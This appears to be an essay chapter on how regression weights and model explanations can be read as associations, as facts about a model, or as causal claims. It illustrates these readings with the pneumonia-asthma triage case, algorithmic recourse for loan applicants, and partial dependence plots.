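*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatists' side and accepts this consequence. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer stated questions about the network. If the questions cover only the output at each input, {A}, {B} and {A, B} answer them equally well. Preferring smaller circuits eliminates {A, B}, the only one that describes the network fully, and still doesn't decide between the other two. If the questions also cover the effects of setting A or B directly, only {A,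 B} answers them all correctly. It is obvious which interventions to add when there are two units, but in a language model, where a backup route may operate only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

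## What a weight licenses someone to do

A weight can serve three purposes, and each needs a different reading:

- *Predicting an outcome.* The weight only has to contribute to accurate forecasts for new cases that arise in the same way as the old ones. A regression coefficient is enough.
- *Changing the model's output.* A rejected loan applicant who wants a higher score needs to know what is a cause inside the fitted model. If changing one input also changes others in real life, the applicant needs to know that too.
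- *Changing the world.* A doctor who raises a dose to help a patient needs the causal coefficient in the system that produced the data.

Serious mistakes happen when someone fits a weight for one purpose and then uses it for another.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example comes from a 1990s project based at the University of Pittsburgh. Its researchers wanted a model that doctors could use to identify low-risk pneumonia patients, because treating mild cases at home is cheaper and more comfortable.

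*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learns if–then rules. The researchers used records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. Each record contained 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure and asthma, and stated whether the patient died in hospital. About 11% of the patients did. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Of the 30% of test patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

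On one of the project's data sets, the rule-learning program produced the surprising rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. None of the 46 findings recorded intensive care, so the explanation had to come from outside the model.

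Some invented numbers show how the association can be right and still make a deadly rule for triage. Suppose that the risks of death are:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary ward | Home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| No asthma | 5% | 10% | 12% |

Suppose doctors send every patient with asthma to intensive care and everyone else to an ordinary ward, and 6% of the patients with asthma die, compared with 10% of the others. A model fitted to these records correctly gives asthma a negative weight, even though asthma raises the risk of death at every level of care. If a hospital uses the model to send the patients with the lowest predicted risk home, it will start with those who have asthma, and their death rate will rise from 6% to 30%. Sending the other patients home would have raised their death rate only from 10% to 12%.

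The negative weight in this example may reflect a causal effect rather than confounding. Asthma leads doctors to choose intensive care, which saves lives, so the total effect of asthma on death may be negative as long as doctors keep doing this. The triage rule fails because it breaks the link between asthma and intensive care. A doctor deciding where to treat a patient needs the difference between that patient's risk at home and in hospital, and the weight on asthma doesn't give this difference, whether or not it is causal.

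Cooper and colleagues had stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The asthma patients violate this assumption. They could not test it because their data included nobody treated at home. A trial that sent patients home at random would have settled whether the assumption held, but Cooper and colleagues considered such a trial unethical.

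Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, likewise acknowledged that their rules really predicted death in hospital. The rules did this well. One set classed 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died, which met the doctors' target of about 1%. But this kind of test cannot reveal the asthma problem, because the test patients received the same care as the patients used for fitting.

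The team decided that the neural networks, its most accurate models, were too risky for real patients, and chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression had also given asthma a negative weight, but the researchers could see that weight and set it to zero or make it positive. They could have corrected the networks for asthma too, but they were more worried about similar patterns they didn't know about.

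Later work suggests that they were right to worry. Caruana and colleagues fitted a *generalised additive model* to data from the same 14,199 patients. This kind of model replaces each weight with a curve that people can inspect, and they added a few terms for pairs of inputs. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model rated the one who died as riskier 86% of the time, compared with 84% for logistic regression. It again linked asthma to lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s network had probably picked up the chest pain pattern as well, but nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it.

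Editing a weight by hand is only a partial remedy, because the new value comes from medical judgement, and records of hospital patients can't show how large it should be. Deleting asthma from the inputs and refitting may shift part of its weight to related inputs such as wheezing.

Better data would help more. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used records of 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some at home. They counted deaths, severe complications and certain emergency admissions to intensive care as bad outcomes, so a patient saved by intensive care no longer automatically counted as a success. But doctors had chosen which patients went home, so any comparison of home and hospital treatment is still open to confounding.

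### Advice to a rejected applicant

*Algorithmic recourse* is advice on what someone rejected by a model could change to get a better decision. The simplest method is to find the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision. This assumes that people can change each input separately.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show what goes wrong with an applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves a loan if

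salary + 5 × balance

reaches $225,000. The applicant's total is $200,000, so going by the weights alone, he needs either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in the bank. But suppose that people in his position save 30% of their salary. Each extra dollar of salary then adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the total, and a raise of $10,000 is enough. The weight of 1 on salary is its direct effect on the score, while the applicant needs its total effect.

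Karimi and colleagues therefore use a causal graph to trace the consequences of each intervention, and search for the one that requires the least effort. They tried this on German credit data with 50 people whom a model had classed as risky. The older kind of advice required 39% more effort on average than the causal method's when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. For example, one 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the older advice, but only one year under the causal method if he also asked for $800 less. These reductions in effort are only as reliable as the causal model, whose equations Karimi and colleagues had estimated by regression. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports later findings that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, but that a probabilistic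 method can use the causal graph alone to find advice that is likely to work.

All of this advice is meant to improve the applicant's score, but following it may not make the applicant more likely to repay. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) call an action *improvement* if it makes the real outcome better and *gaming* if it changes only the prediction.

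Suppose that a lender predicts people's ability to repay from their income and their number of credit accounts in good standing. Measure everything from its average, in convenient units, and let

ability = income + E
accounts = ability + N

where income, E and N are independent with variance 1. People who can repay tend to have more accounts, but having more accounts doesn't help anyone repay. The least-squares prediction is

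score = 0.5 × income + 0.5 × accounts

The two inputs have equal weights, but acting on them has very different results:

| Action | Change in score | Change in ability to repay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open 2 dummy accounts | +1 | 0 |
| Raise income by 1 | +1 | +1 |

Raising income by 1 adds 0.5 to the score directly. It also raises the ability to repay, and with it the number of genuine accounts, which adds another 0.5. Both weights are 0.5, but raising income by 1 raises the ability to repay by 1, while opening accounts doesn't change it. The dummy accounts may not help for long. If every applicant opens two, the lender's next model will subtract 1 from every score, which cancels the gain.

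König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, measured how often this happens in simulations with known causes. In one, an employer's model predicted programming skill partly from activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The advice from both the simple method and the causal method of Karimi and colleagues was only to polish the applicant's GitHub profile, for example by adding more commits. In all three simulations where gaming the model was worthwhile, almost nobody who followed such advice improved. The advice also often failed with other models fitted to the same data that predicted about equally well. Lenders and employers regularly refit their models, so an applicant could follow the advice fully and still be rejected.

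König and colleagues instead recommend only actions that are likely to improve the real outcome, such as getting a degree. An accurate model's predictions should then reflect the improvement. For example, if an action gives people a 95% chance of becoming qualified and the model accepts anyone whose predicted chance is above 50%, it will accept at least 90% of those who take the action, because with fewer acceptances the predictions could not average 95%. This guarantee requires a causal graph with no hidden confounders, and a degree takes much more effort than a few commits. König and colleagues accept both limitations.

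Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study what happens when a lender keeps refitting its model as applicants respond to it. In their experiments, as these responses grew stronger, a model fitted without regard to them performed increasingly worse than one that allowed for them. The experiments assumed the causal graph and estimated the weights on its arrows by regression. For the real data, which covered 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, the outcome was also a logistic regression score rather than a record of repayment. The results therefore support the claim about feedback but are no evidence that real borrowers who followed recourse advice would repay more.

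For someone who wants to challenge a decision instead of adapting to it, a fact about the model is the right kind of evidence. König and colleagues imagine an event that turns a visitor away because a model associates her country of origin with a high risk of Covid. She can object that the model would have given her a lower risk if she were from somewhere else. Her objection doesn't depend on whether her country of origin affects infection.

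### When a response plot is causal

Many models have no single weight for an input, so analysts plot how the predictions change with that input instead. To make a *partial dependence plot*, they set the input to the same value for every case in the data, leave the other inputs as recorded, and average the predictions. They repeat this for a range of values and plot the averages as a curve.

In 2021 the statisticians Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie pointed out that the average shown in a partial dependence plot has the same formula as Pearl's adjustment for confounders. The plot therefore estimates the effect of intervening on an input if the model predicts well and the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion, which excludes any input affected by the plotted one.

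In the dose example, each plot is a straight line whose slope is the input's weight. With dose and illness as inputs, the dose plot therefore shows the drug's true effect, but the illness plot leaves out the part of the illness's effect that passes through the dose. Adding the clinic ratings as an input gives the slope of the dose plot the wrong sign.

The age curve in the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues can't be the total effect of growing older. The model's other inputs include heart disease, kidney failure and cancer, which all become more common with age, and the curve leaves out any effect age has on risk through them. It is still easy to read the curve causally. Risk is flat up to age 50, climbs steeply from the late sixties and jumps at 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues wonder whether the jump at 67 reflects retirement and changes in health insurance.

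A partial dependence plot can also slope when the input has no connection with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues list these plots among the methods that assign importance to such inputs, which are called suppressor variables.

### When a good prediction is enough

Many decisions don't require a causal reading of the weights. Someone who takes an umbrella because the barometer is falling can rely on the association between barometer readings and rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain and people already know that it keeps them dry. The same holds for any decision that doesn't affect the outcome, or whose effect on the outcome is already known.

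*Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) therefore calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers, though it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. In the invented table, an insurer that expects 6% of patients with asthma and 10% of the others to die will be right for as long as hospitals treat both groups as before. If the insurer "corrected" the weight on asthma, its forecasts would get worse.

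Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. One patient had a predicted chance of 93%, and the inputs that contributed most were counts of earlier hospital stays. Even if those stays don't cause the next one, a hospital can use the forecast to plan its beds. Choosing whom to call after discharge is harder, because the patients most likely to return may not be the ones a call would help.

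Using only causal weights can make predictions much worse. If the lender in the loan example used income alone, it would remove the incentive to open dummy accounts, but its average squared error would double from 0.5 to 1. Causal structure can also be irrelevant to the task. Two of the eight methods in the 1997 pneumonia study came from research on discovering causal graphs, and Cooper and colleagues noted that several graphs may fit the data equally well. Which graph is right doesn't matter for predicting deaths, though it would matter for predicting the effects of treatments.

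This defence of prediction holds only while new cases arise in the same way as past ones. A lender that only wants accurate forecasts does not need causal weights until applicants learn which inputs raise their scores. After that, the lender has to know which inputs applicants can change without changing their ability to repay.

### How to word a claim about a weight

One weight can support three different sentences. Take the weight of +1 on the dose in the model that also includes illness:

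| Claim | Sentence | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | "Among equally ill patients, those on one more unit of the drug recovered by one unit more on average." | Enough records of the patients in question, and a check that a straight line fits them |
| Fact about the model | "Entering a dose one unit higher, with illness unchanged, raises the predicted recovery by one unit." | The model's weights, or two runs of the model |
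| Causal claim | "Giving patients one more unit of the drug raises their recovery by one unit on average." | A trial that assigns doses at random, or good reasons to think that illness is the only confounder, with a calculation of how strong an omitted one would have to be |

Verbs such as "lowers", "drives" and "affects" blur these differences. Caruana and colleagues warn readers that their models rest on correlation, yet they also write that the model found "that having asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia". A more careful report of the association would be: "Among patients treated in hospital, those with asthma died less often than others with similar findings." In the model, recording asthma reduces the predicted risk.

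A causal claim should also specify the action and what stays the same. "Asthma reduces deaths as long as doctors send these patients to intensive care" may well be true. The triage rule relied on a different claim, "Patients with asthma are safer at home than other patients", which records of hospital patients alone can't support.
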